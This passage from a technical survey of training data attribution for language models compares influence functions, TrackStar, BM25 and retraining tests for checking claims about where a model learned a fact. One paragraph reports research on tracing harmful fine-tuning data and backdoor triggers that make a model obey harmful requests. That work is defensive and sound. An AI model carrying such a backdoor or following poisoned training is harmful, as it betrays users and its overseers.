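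They measured support with MRR. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a single retrieved document, called a tail-patch step, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. A method's tail-patch score is this change averaged over all facts and the top ten documents the method retrieves for each.

| Searched text | Documents chosen by | Support (MRR) | Tail-patch score (percentage points) |
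|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Labels marking the fact | | +0.52 |
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Embeddings | 0.620 | +0.31 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| C4 | Embeddings | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 |

On C4, BM25 was better at finding support, but a training step on one of TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much as a step on one of BM25's. The first row is more surprising. A step on a sentence that states the fact raised the probability less than a step on one of TrackStar's sentences, even though for half of the facts none of TrackStar's top ten was labelled as stating the fact. With only the top sentence for each fact, TrackStar still scored +1.90 and the labelled sentences +0.89, so averaging over ten results doesn't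 explain the gap.

### What does one extra step measure?

A tail-patch step measures what a document would add to a model that has finished training, which can be very different from what it added when the model first trained on it. Suppose a page on Curie first raised the probability of "Warsaw" from 10% to 30%, and later pages raised it to 95%. Another step on the same page can add at most 5 percentage points, and will probably add much less because the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 100%. The page that taught the fact could therefore have a tail-patch score near zero.

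A tail-patch step also differs from a step in the original run because it uses only one document and its effect is measured immediately. Each step in the original run used about a thousand stretches of text, and later training could reinforce or erase what the model had learned from a page.

Chang and colleagues also split their Wikipedia results by whether the model already knew the fact. For facts it got right, the labelled sentences scored +0.32 and TrackStar's scored +0.69, more than twice as high. For facts it got wrong, the scores were +1.10 and +1.42, so TrackStar's was less than a third higher. When the model doesn't yet know a fact, training on a sentence that states it helps nearly as much as training on what TrackStar finds. This suggests that the labelled sentences scored badly partly because the model already knew the facts they state.

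The Wikipedia search may also include candidates that were never in the model's training data, because the model trained on C4 rather than on this collection of sentences. The scores of those candidates show only what they could teach the model. The C4 search doesn't have this problem.

Using tail-patch scores to judge TrackStar is also somewhat circular. TrackStar ranks documents by a corrected version of the gradient dot product, and that dot product roughly predicts the effect of a small training step. This gives TrackStar an advantage over BM25 but didn't guarantee the result. On C4, a version of TrackStar without the scaling to length 1 and the curvature correction should have predicted the effect of a step at least as well, yet it scored only +0.04. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections remove noise. I would still put more weight on experiments that delete the documents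 and retrain the model.

### What the influential passages contain

For facts whose two entities were named together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Across all facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer.

Chang and colleagues think that many of the other passages shape the model's priors, or what it would guess if it knew nothing about the person or place. When the model answered that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, the top passage was a genealogical record of a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849, who married a Sofia Johansdotter. The record doesn't mention a language, but names of this kind appear together in it. When the model was asked whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage stated that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. A model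 that has learned this naming pattern can get most of the answer from the word "Disneyland".

A few passages had no apparent connection to the answer. The top result for Cadillac's origin in Detroit was an episode listing for a comics podcast, which Chang and colleagues attributed to noise. They didn't retrain the model with any of these passages removed, so the role of priors is a plausible but unmeasured explanation for the rankings.

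If the interpretation is right, a model can give a correct answer that no document taught it. It may never have learned anything about this particular Lars Johansson. A statement naming his biography as the source would then be false, even if the biography is in the training data and says he speaks Swedish.

The model's wrong answers also suggest that it guesses. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of them and found that, for 28.5%, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were not really wrong. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset's answer was "comedian". Far more of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, as we would expect if the model was guessing from partial information.

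### Does influence move closer to support in better models?

TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as the model grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. But the trend is in TrackStar's rankings, not in the effect of removing passages, so it could also mean that a better model's gradients are easier to search with. Even with the largest model, the labelled sentences had a lower tail-patch score than TrackStar's top passages.

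A study of larger models appears to show the opposite trend. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data of two Cohere models. They asked each model 40 factual questions and looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter model.

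This is weak evidence against the trend, because the two models had only 16 questions in common. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and Ruis and colleagues give this as the reason for its lower figure. Both figures may also be too low. The sample held 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so it may have left out the documents that stated an answer. Each model also answered half of its questions wrongly, and a document with the right answer need not have influenced a wrong answer.

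Still, 500 documents are only 0.01% of the sample, so finding the answer among them for half the questions is probably far better than chance. Some of the documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, and a BM25 search with an English query would probably miss those.

For mathematical questions, the 500 most influential documents included the answer for 7.4% of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. Ruis and colleagues found lower-ranked documents with steps of the answer for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample. The influential documents tended to show the same method with other numbers, or to give it as a formula or computer code, and a model that has learned the method can answer a question that no document answers.

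### Deleting the documents and retraining

Park and colleagues ran an early removal test on the real half of FTRACE. They picked 50 facts that mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They then deleted training examples in three ways and fine-tuned new models on what was left. The first two ways were to delete the 500 examples that TRAK or BM25 ranked highest for each fact. The third was to delete every example that the benchmark's labels marked as stating one of the facts.

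| Examples deleted | Number deleted | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by TRAK | 17,914 | 34 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 18,146 | 10 |
| Labelled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12 |

The models answered every question correctly at first, and still answered 88% correctly after every labelled example was removed. TRAK scored much lower than BM25 on the benchmark, with an MRR of 0.42 against 0.77. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to the benchmark, which measures how well a method finds examples that support a fact, whereas TRAK is designed to find examples that influence the model's output (they call this "behavior tracing").

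TRAK's advantage over the labels is smaller than it looks, because the labels led to fewer deletions. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points per thousand examples deleted using TRAK and 1.1 points per thousand deleted using the labels. This correction is crude, because the effect may not be proportional to the number of deletions. The test also didn't include random deletions for comparison, so some of the smaller drops could be ordinary variation between training runs.

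A model could still know a fact after losing every example labeled as stating it, because the labels may have missed some. Park and colleagues also suggest that a model can infer that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one example saying that it is in Giza and another saying that Giza is in Egypt. Or it can follow a pattern, using a sentence about Bulgaria and Bulgarians to work out that a person from Korea is a Korean. Pretraining may also have taught the model part of many facts, and this test could delete only fine-tuning examples.

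Sindlinger and colleagues avoided that last problem, because they trained their small models from scratch. Deleting the sentences likely to teach the facts reduced accuracy by only 3.2 points on Wikipedia (from 20.5% to 17.3%). On their second corpus, part of a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text called Common Corpus, it fell by 3.7 points (from 18.8% to 15.1%). But these small net changes hide larger ones in both directions:

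| Outcome | Wikipedia, facts | Common Corpus, facts |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 398 | 61 |
| Only the full model right | 261 | 52 |
| Only the filtered model right | 158 | 30 |
| Both models wrong | 2,404 | 458 |

The filtered Wikipedia model missed 40% of the facts that the full model answered correctly, and the filtered Common Corpus model missed 46%. The losses look small overall because the filtered models also got some new facts right. Sindlinger and colleagues think this happened because the questions were multiple-choice. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, makes Warsaw a less likely answer when the question asks for the Czech capital, so the model can choose Prague. Chance probably contributed too, because they trained each model only once, with the data in a different order, and some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the deletions.

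The 261 lost facts are the ones the model is most likely to have learned from the deleted Wikipedia sentences. Even for these, most of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one half of the fact, and 19% contained both.

K-FAC may still have found the cause. The filter had also deleted many sentences that named only one half, so some of K-FAC's top sentences were probably among those whose removal made the model forget. The experiment can't show which kind of sentence mattered more, because it removed both kinds together.

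Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested the two kinds separately. They took OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters back to an early point in pretraining, just before each model learned a group of facts. They replaced some documents in the next stretch of data with unrelated ones, repeated that stretch of training, and tested whether the model still learned the facts.

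When the researchers replaced every document that named both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models still learned many of the facts, though fewer than before. Their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above what they would get by always giving the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that named either half, the models did no better than that baseline. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the drops.

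Documents that mention only Paris or only France therefore seem to help teach that Paris is the capital of France. This makes the single-name sentences in the influence rankings look less like mistakes. However, the second replacement changed 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% for the first, so a smaller and better-chosen set might have had the same effect. The facts that survived the first replacement may also have done so partly because of earlier training, which Nadkarni and colleagues left unchanged.

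Nadkarni and colleagues also used BM25 to choose which documents to replace for multiple-choice exam questions. On MMLU, a broad exam, replacing those documents reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions it had just learned from 85% to 47%. Replacing documents chosen by an embedding method reduced it to 57%. BM25's choices led to the larger drop for both models on all three exams. So word matching can find documents that affect a model's answers, and BM25's weak result in the test of TRAK doesn't hold everywhere. They didn't try a gradient method, which might have done even better.

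### Fifty documents and one fact

All these experiments delete documents in groups, and the effect of deleting a group can be very different from the sum of the effects of deleting each document alone. Suppose fifty pages state Curie's birthplace, and each gives the model an independent 10% chance of learning it. After training on n of the pages, the model knows the fact with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 99.5% for all fifty. Deleting one page lowers that probability by only about 0.06 percentage points, but deleting all fifty lowers it to zero. Real pages are not independent, but redundancy can likewise make the effect of deleting any one of them small.

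| Pages in the training data | Chance that the model knows the fact | Loss from removing one more page |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.06 points |
| 25 | 92.8% | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 65.1% | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 41.0% | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10 points |

Removing any one of the fifty pages and keeping the rest causes a drop of 0.06 points, which no experiment would detect. These fifty leave-one-out effects add up to about 3 points, but removing all fifty pages causes a drop of 99.5. A method could therefore estimate every leave-one-out effect perfectly and still miss 97% of the pages' combined effect. Park and colleagues point out that the great majority of attribution methods treat the importance of a group as the sum of the importances of its members.

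Deleting one document at a time can also overstate each document's influence. Suppose a model infers that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one page about the pyramid and another about Giza, neither of which states the fact. Removing either page erases the answer, so each page's leave-one-out effect equals the combined effect of both, and the two effects add up to twice the total influence.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid both errors. A page's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the pages could be added to the training data. The fifty Curie pages would get about 2 points each, for a total of exactly 99.5. The two pyramid pages would each get half the credit. But estimating these values means training models on many subsets of the data, and Park and colleagues say this takes thousands of models or more.

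Deleting whole groups is cheaper, but someone has to choose the groups. Fifty pages can form more than 10¹⁵ of them.

### What "the source" can mean

"I know this from Wikipedia" refers to a whole collection, so the natural group to delete is every Wikipedia article. Suppose eight of the fifty Curie pages are Wikipedia articles. Without them, the model would still have a 98.8% chance of learning her birthplace. With only those eight, the chance would be 57%. In this example, the Wikipedia articles are not necessary for the answer, though they would more likely than not have been sufficient on their own.

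In the strict sense, a document is "the source" of a fact only if the model would not have known the fact without it. This definition works best when only one page states the fact. In that case, a deletion test could in principle show whether the page was the source.

A looser meaning is that the document contributed to the answer. Nadkarni and colleagues use a standard definition of a causal effect, under which something can be a cause even if there are other causes and removing it wouldn't eliminate the behaviour. By this definition, all fifty pages are causes of the answer, and perhaps pages that never state it are too. To keep the ordinary meaning of "source", we would also have to require that the document support the answer.

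We could instead look for the page after which the model first got the answer right, though that page may have added only a little to what the model had learned from earlier ones. It may not even have been needed, since in the OLMo 2 experiments the models still learned many facts after every document naming both halves of the fact was removed from that stretch of training.

People also use "source" for the place where information originated. If thirty of the fifty pages copied Curie's birthplace from Wikipedia, a historian would call Wikipedia the source of all thirty. Deleting Wikipedia's own articles from the training data would leave the copies in place, so the articles would appear to have little influence on the answer. Attribution methods trace an answer to items in the training data but don't identify which items were copied from others.

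When a model names a source for a famous fact, the most reasonable interpretation is probably that the source states the fact and was one of many that helped teach it. Wikipedia will nearly always meet both conditions if its articles are in the training data, so it is a safe guess.

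## How noisy are influence scores?

An influence score for Wikipedia's article on Curie can mislead because the formula's result differs from what retraining would give, because retraining gives a different result each time, or because another attribution method would score the article differently. These errors need different remedies, and some published arguments about influence functions come from confusing them.

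### Comparing the formula with retraining

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence scores on small networks and image classifiers. They deleted one training example at a time, trained the model further without it, and recorded the change in loss on a test example. They then compared these changes with the influence scores using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

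On a network small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50, even though Basu and colleagues tested only the 40 training images with the highest scores. The small network's correlation was also much lower for training images with middling scores.

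Accuracy also depended on the query. For one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, so a method that works well on some facts may fail on Curie's birthplace.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model a little longer without deleting anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68, which could easily be larger than the effect of deleting one image.

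### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the formula is fairly accurate but estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. They divided the gap between the two into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution from the one reached by training the finished model further.
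2. Damping, the constant added to the curvature, keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
3. If the original training stopped early, retraining also changes the model by training it for longer.
4. The formula uses a straight line to approximate a curve.
5. Software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

The first three parts dominated in every type of neural network tested, including a two-layer language model, where early stopping mattered most. In the earlier example of fitting θ to 2, 4, 6 and 12, suppose training stops early at 5, on its way to 6. If we then delete 12 and train to the end, θ moves to 4, a change of −1. Without the deletion, θ would have moved to 6, so the deletion accounts for −2 and the extra training for +1. The influence formula gives −1.75, which is close to the deletion's effect but far from the total change of −1.

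The quantity that the formula does estimate is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θₛ stands for the finished model's parameters, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

with ε = 1/N for the removal of one document. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the predictions on training example i have moved from the finished model's predictions. If y and yₛ are the new and old outputs on that example, it is

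D(y, yₛ) = L(y) − L(yₛ) − ∇L(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ).

For a language model, minimizing this term amounts to training on the same text with the finished model's own probabilities as targets instead of the actual next tokens. The last term is the damping, with strength λ. We are asking how the finished model would change if we made it slightly worse at predicting document z while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values.

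The table gives Spearman correlations between influence estimates and three measured quantities, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training the finished model further | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

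Each figure is based on only 20 deletions, so anything between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily be chance. The PBRF figures are still clearly better than those in the other two columns. Some of the retraining correlations from Bae and colleagues may be lower than those from Basu and colleagues because Bae and colleagues deleted random examples, most of which probably had tiny effects.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for checking a source statement, because it starts from the finished model and penalizes changes to the model's predictions on every other page that says "Warsaw". A page can therefore score low simply because other pages contain the same fact.

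### Another seed, another effect

Training starts from random parameters and uses the data in a random order. A random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines both. Training on the same data with a different seed produces a different model, and deleting the same page from the data has a different effect.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a document's influence as a difference between two distributions. Both are distributions of some measurement, such as the loss on "Warsaw", over many training runs, one with the document and one without it. We can compare their means, variances or overall shapes, and the choice can change which example ranks as most influential. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one example shifted the mean prediction most. Removing a different example changed the whole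 distribution most, although it moved the mean only modestly, and it made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

Suppose the loss on "Warsaw" has a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds. Removing page A raises the loss by 0.02 on average, and removing page B raises it by 0.01, so A matters twice as much. If we retrain once without each page, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of about 0.14, fourteen times the true difference of 0.01. Assuming normally distributed noise, the chance of ranking A above B is:

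| Training runs without each page | Chance of the right ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

One run is little better than a coin toss, because there is a 44% chance that removing A will appear to lower the loss, as if A had made the answer less likely. The effect of deleting every page that states the fact would be much easier to measure. If deleting them all raised the loss by 1.0, a single pair of runs would almost certainly detect the change.

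This noise also limits how well any method can do in a leave-one-out test. If the true effects of different pages have a standard deviation of 0.01 and retraining adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the effects measured by retraining once without each page. The low ImageNet correlations are therefore weak evidence against the formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out testing is noisy but not broken.

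They also prove that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods' results reached about 0.9 late in training. The proof still assumes that training settles at a minimum, but developers usually stop training large language models before that point.

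The model that gave the answer may also have learned the fact mostly from page B because it happened to see that page first, even if page A matters more on average across training runs. MAGIC avoids this problem by fixing the seed, but its ranking may not hold for another model trained on the same data.

### Sampling instead of inverting the Hessian

If the loss has no curvature in some direction, the Hessian is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. Damping avoids this but makes the scores depend on the constant chosen. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse with a covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together:

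influence of z on q = −Cov(L(z), L(q)).

To estimate it, they continue training from the finished model with random noise added to each step and a pull back towards the original parameters. They record the losses on the document and the query as the parameters wander. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training more on the document should lower the query's loss, so the document is a proponent. (The minus sign makes proponents negative, because the formula gives the effect of upweighting.)

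In the example of fitting a mean, when θ moves randomly by small amounts around 6, the covariance between a number's loss and the loss on the query at 3 is proportional to 12 for the number 2, 6 for 4, 0 for 6 and −18 for 12. The influence estimates of 3, 1.5, 0 and −4.5 are in the same proportions. Whenever the Hessian has an inverse, the leading term of the Bayesian version is the ordinary influence function.

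On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining on random subsets about as well as EK-FAC, the Kronecker-factored approximation. On Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, they did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. Kreer and colleagues also ran the method on models with billions of parameters, but there they compared how much computation the methods needed and did not test the scores by retraining.

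The method has settings for the step size, the noise level and the strength of the pull, and nobody yet knows how best to choose them for language models. The noise level and the pull are part of the score's definition. In a direction without curvature, they determine how far the parameters move, so the score still depends on the user's choice, much as it does with damping.

### Do the scores work on language models?

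In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that the functions mostly do not work. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They then tested influence functions on three tasks: finding the harmful training examples behind a harmful answer, finding examples of the same class as a test question, and finding examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that makes the model obey harmful requests.

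The table shows how often the example ranked first by each of four methods was of the expected kind for Llama 2. Two of the methods, LiSSA and DataInf, approximate influence functions. The others are plain gradient matching and RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

| Task | Gradient matching | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
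| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same grammatical task | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Same trigger, one trigger in the data | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Same trigger, five in the data | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

The class task is weak evidence about influence, because an example of the same class need not be the one that mattered most, but the harmful-data task is stronger evidence. Llama 2 answered only 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign examples alone, and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of 20 harmful and 230 benign examples. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, yet gradient matching and LiSSA almost never ranked one first. When the model explained how to commit insider trading, for example, LiSSA's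 top example was a benign explanation of linear regression. Choosing at random would have put a harmful example first 8% of the time, so these failures are systematic errors and not just noise.

Li and colleagues propose three causes:

- Damping may overwhelm the Hessian. They argue that, after LoRA fine-tuning, the loss has curvature in relatively few directions, so the damped inverse is close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix and barely changes the gradients. This would explain why LiSSA and gradient matching agree so closely. However, they illustrated it with simulated matrices, and the correction could still matter if the gradients lie mainly in the few curved directions.
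- It is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of influence functions fluctuated between checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high.
- Changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Benign and harmful fine-tuning both moved the parameters a distance of 0.13, but with very different effects on safety.

The evidence for the last cause is weaker than it looks, because influence functions also depend on the direction of a change. The benign and harmful models ended up 0.18 apart, as we would expect if each had moved 0.13 at right angles to the other.

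### Rewriting the influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found the rankings more useful, though not for the purpose the formula was derived for. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, they used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they changed 2.5% of the examples and retrained with the data in a fixed order.

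Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Luo and colleagues got much better results when they kept the questions but rewrote the responses. Rewriting them as refusals made the model decline to answer more often, and rewriting them as answers made it decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

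They repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with OLMo 2 7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are safer. The model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Ranked most helpful | Ranked most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
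| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

"Helpful" and "harmful" here describe an example's predicted effect on refusals, not its content. Deleting the most helpful examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones, when it should have lowered it more. Doubling their weight should have raised the score but lowered it slightly. Rewriting them to discourage refusal halved the score. The advantage over rewriting random examples varied, though. On another safety test, the score was 0.334 after rewriting the most helpful examples and 0.346 after rewriting random ones.

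Influence functions therefore seem to find examples that concern the right behaviour, even when they misjudge what the original text contributed. This helps a developer who wants to change the model, but it does little to check a model's statement about its source. "I know this from Wikipedia" is a claim about what the model learned from the article as written, while rewriting the article to say "Kraków" would test what the model could have learned from a different version. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

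### Choosing a method to suit a claim

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods directly: four based on gradients, three on the model's internal states, two on external embedding models and three on shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each, then used every method to score 1,000 random documents for each pair of model and dataset.

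The study measured agreement between full rankings with the Spearman correlation and tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only between methods of the same type. Between types, only pairs of a word-overlap method and an embedding method exceeded 65%. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The broad pattern was similar across models and datasets.

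Even the 75% figure overstates agreement. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule could reverse the ranking, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would predict each other perfectly. This may partly explain why plain gradients predicted the Hessian-corrected scores well even though the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

Some disagreement between word matching and gradient methods is reasonable, because word matching is used to find text that supports a fact, while gradient methods estimate influence. Disagreement among gradient methods is harder to justify, because they are all meant to estimate influence.

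Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports a desired claim about the data and ignore negative results from others. A company that wanted to credit Wikipedia, or to avoid crediting a newspaper, could run several methods and publish only the most favorable result. Suppose each of twelve methods has a 5% chance of wrongly placing a given article in its top ten. If their errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one method will do so. Methods of the same type probably share many errors, but even with four independent methods the chance would be 19%.

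## What does a check cost, and who can run it?

A gradient method has to calculate a gradient for every training document before it can rank any of them. These gradients don't depend on the query, so an investigator who stores them has to calculate them only once. Each later query needs one new gradient and a comparison with the stored ones.

### The size of a gradient index

A full gradient has one number per parameter, which for a model with 8 billion parameters comes to 16 GB per training example. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, give this figure for numbers of two bytes each. Full gradients for the 365 million web passages behind TrackStar would fill 5.8 billion gigabytes. TrackStar therefore shortens each gradient to 65,536 numbers. At four bytes per number, the index takes

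365,000,000 × 65,536 × 4 ≈ 96 trillion bytes.

Chang and colleagues report 87 TB, which is the same amount if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes (about 1.1 trillion).

The gradients also take a lot of computing. Calculating one requires the same forward and backward pass as a training step, so calculating one for every passage takes roughly as much computing as training on the whole corpus once. Chang and colleagues' model trained on its corpus twice, so their index needed about half as much computing as the training run. For a model trained on most of its data only once, the index would need about as much as the training run.

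Queries take much less compute, and they spend most of their time reading from disk. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) ran 487 queries against a 575-gigabyte index for GPT-2 small, using an earlier method called LoGRA. The batch took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. At that reading speed, one pass through TrackStar's index, which can serve many queries, would take nearly nine hours, or about five minutes if a hundred disks shared the work.

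### Scaling up to trillions of tokens

OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens, about 29 times as many as TrackStar. The table estimates what several kinds of index would need for each corpus, under these assumptions:

- Passages average 440 tokens, as in TrackStar's corpus.
- The GPU time is for a model with 32 billion parameters. Heo and colleagues processed one fine-tuning example in 0.247 seconds on a single Nvidia B200, a recent graphics processor (GPU), and pretraining passages may be longer or shorter.
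- A span index, the kind OLMoTrace uses, takes two bytes for each token and five for its position in the sorted list.
- An embedding index grows in proportion to the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which takes 808 GB for 1.5 trillion tokens.

| | 160 billion tokens | 4.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 365 million | 10.5 billion |
| Gradient index, TrackStar's format | 96 TB | 2,750 TB |
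| Gradient index, Heo and colleagues' format | 42 TB | 1,210 TB |
| GPU time for the gradients | 25,000 hours | 720,000 hours |
| Span index | 1.1 TB | 32 TB |
| Embedding index | 0.09 TB | 2.5 TB |

Calculating the gradients for the larger corpus would take a thousand GPUs a month. A large AI company could afford this, but few universities could. The span index is about 85 times smaller than TrackStar's and needs no GPUs.

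Storing the gradients doesn't help someone who wants to check only one source statement, because the first query needs a full pass over the training data anyway. EK-FAC usually works without a stored index. In the GPT-2 test, it kept only 2.1 GB of curvature statistics but took 20 hours for a batch of queries, because it recalculated every training gradient. It was also the most accurate method in that test. Its scores correlated at 0.39 with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data, compared with 0.34 for the best method that used stored gradients.

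### Curvature and retraining

Correcting for curvature takes extra passes through the data. Sindlinger and colleagues count no extra passes for plain gradient similarity, one each for TrackStar and K-FAC, and two for EK-FAC. With a model of about 4 billion parameters and only 500 short documents, Yu and colleagues needed 45 minutes to fit EK-FAC's curvature and 87 minutes to score the documents. Their repair for diluted scores adds scoring time because it needs a separate score for every token. With 2,500 documents, it raised the scoring time from an estimated 435 minutes to 556.

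Better software can make these checks faster. The library presented in *dattri-LLM* (2026) ran K-FAC and EK-FAC 3.8 times as fast, on average, as another library, LogIX, when both used the same compression and batch size.

Retraining takes more compute than any other check, even for small models. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, for their controlled study of GPT-2-style models. They estimate that repeating the reported experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours.

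In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues used EK-FAC to find sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing it. Fitting and scoring took 190 GPU-hours. To test the scores, they trained 275 models of 67 million parameters each, which took about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs, or at least thirty times as much compute as fitting and scoring.

The retraining did show that the scores were informative. For all 15 patterns, deleting the 60,000 top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. But each deletion removed 2.5% of the corpus, so the test doesn't show whether the scores for individual sentences were right. Dai and colleagues would not have had the resources to run the same test on larger models.

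### Cheaper checks and their risks

#### Searching part of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences because scoring the full corpus would have cost too much. They then added the sentences they had identified as likely to teach each fact. An investigator checking a model's real source statement doesn't know which documents to add. A random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including Wikipedia's article on Curie. If forty pages state her birthplace, there is a 67% chance that the sample contains none of them.

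Selecting candidates with BM25 would keep most of those pages. But it would drop influential pages that share few words with the answer, so the investigator could not find out whether such a page mattered more than the article.

#### Shortening the gradients

When Li and colleagues cut LoGRA's index for GPT-2 from 575 GB to 144 GB and then to 36 GB, LoGRA's correlation with retraining results fell from 0.31 to 0.21 and then to 0.14. Compression may harm the tracing of facts more than the tracing of most other things a model learns. TrackStar's results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536 numbers per gradient, where Chang and colleagues stopped for lack of memory. They suspect that facts need many numbers per gradient because separate facts about so many people and places are hard to compress.

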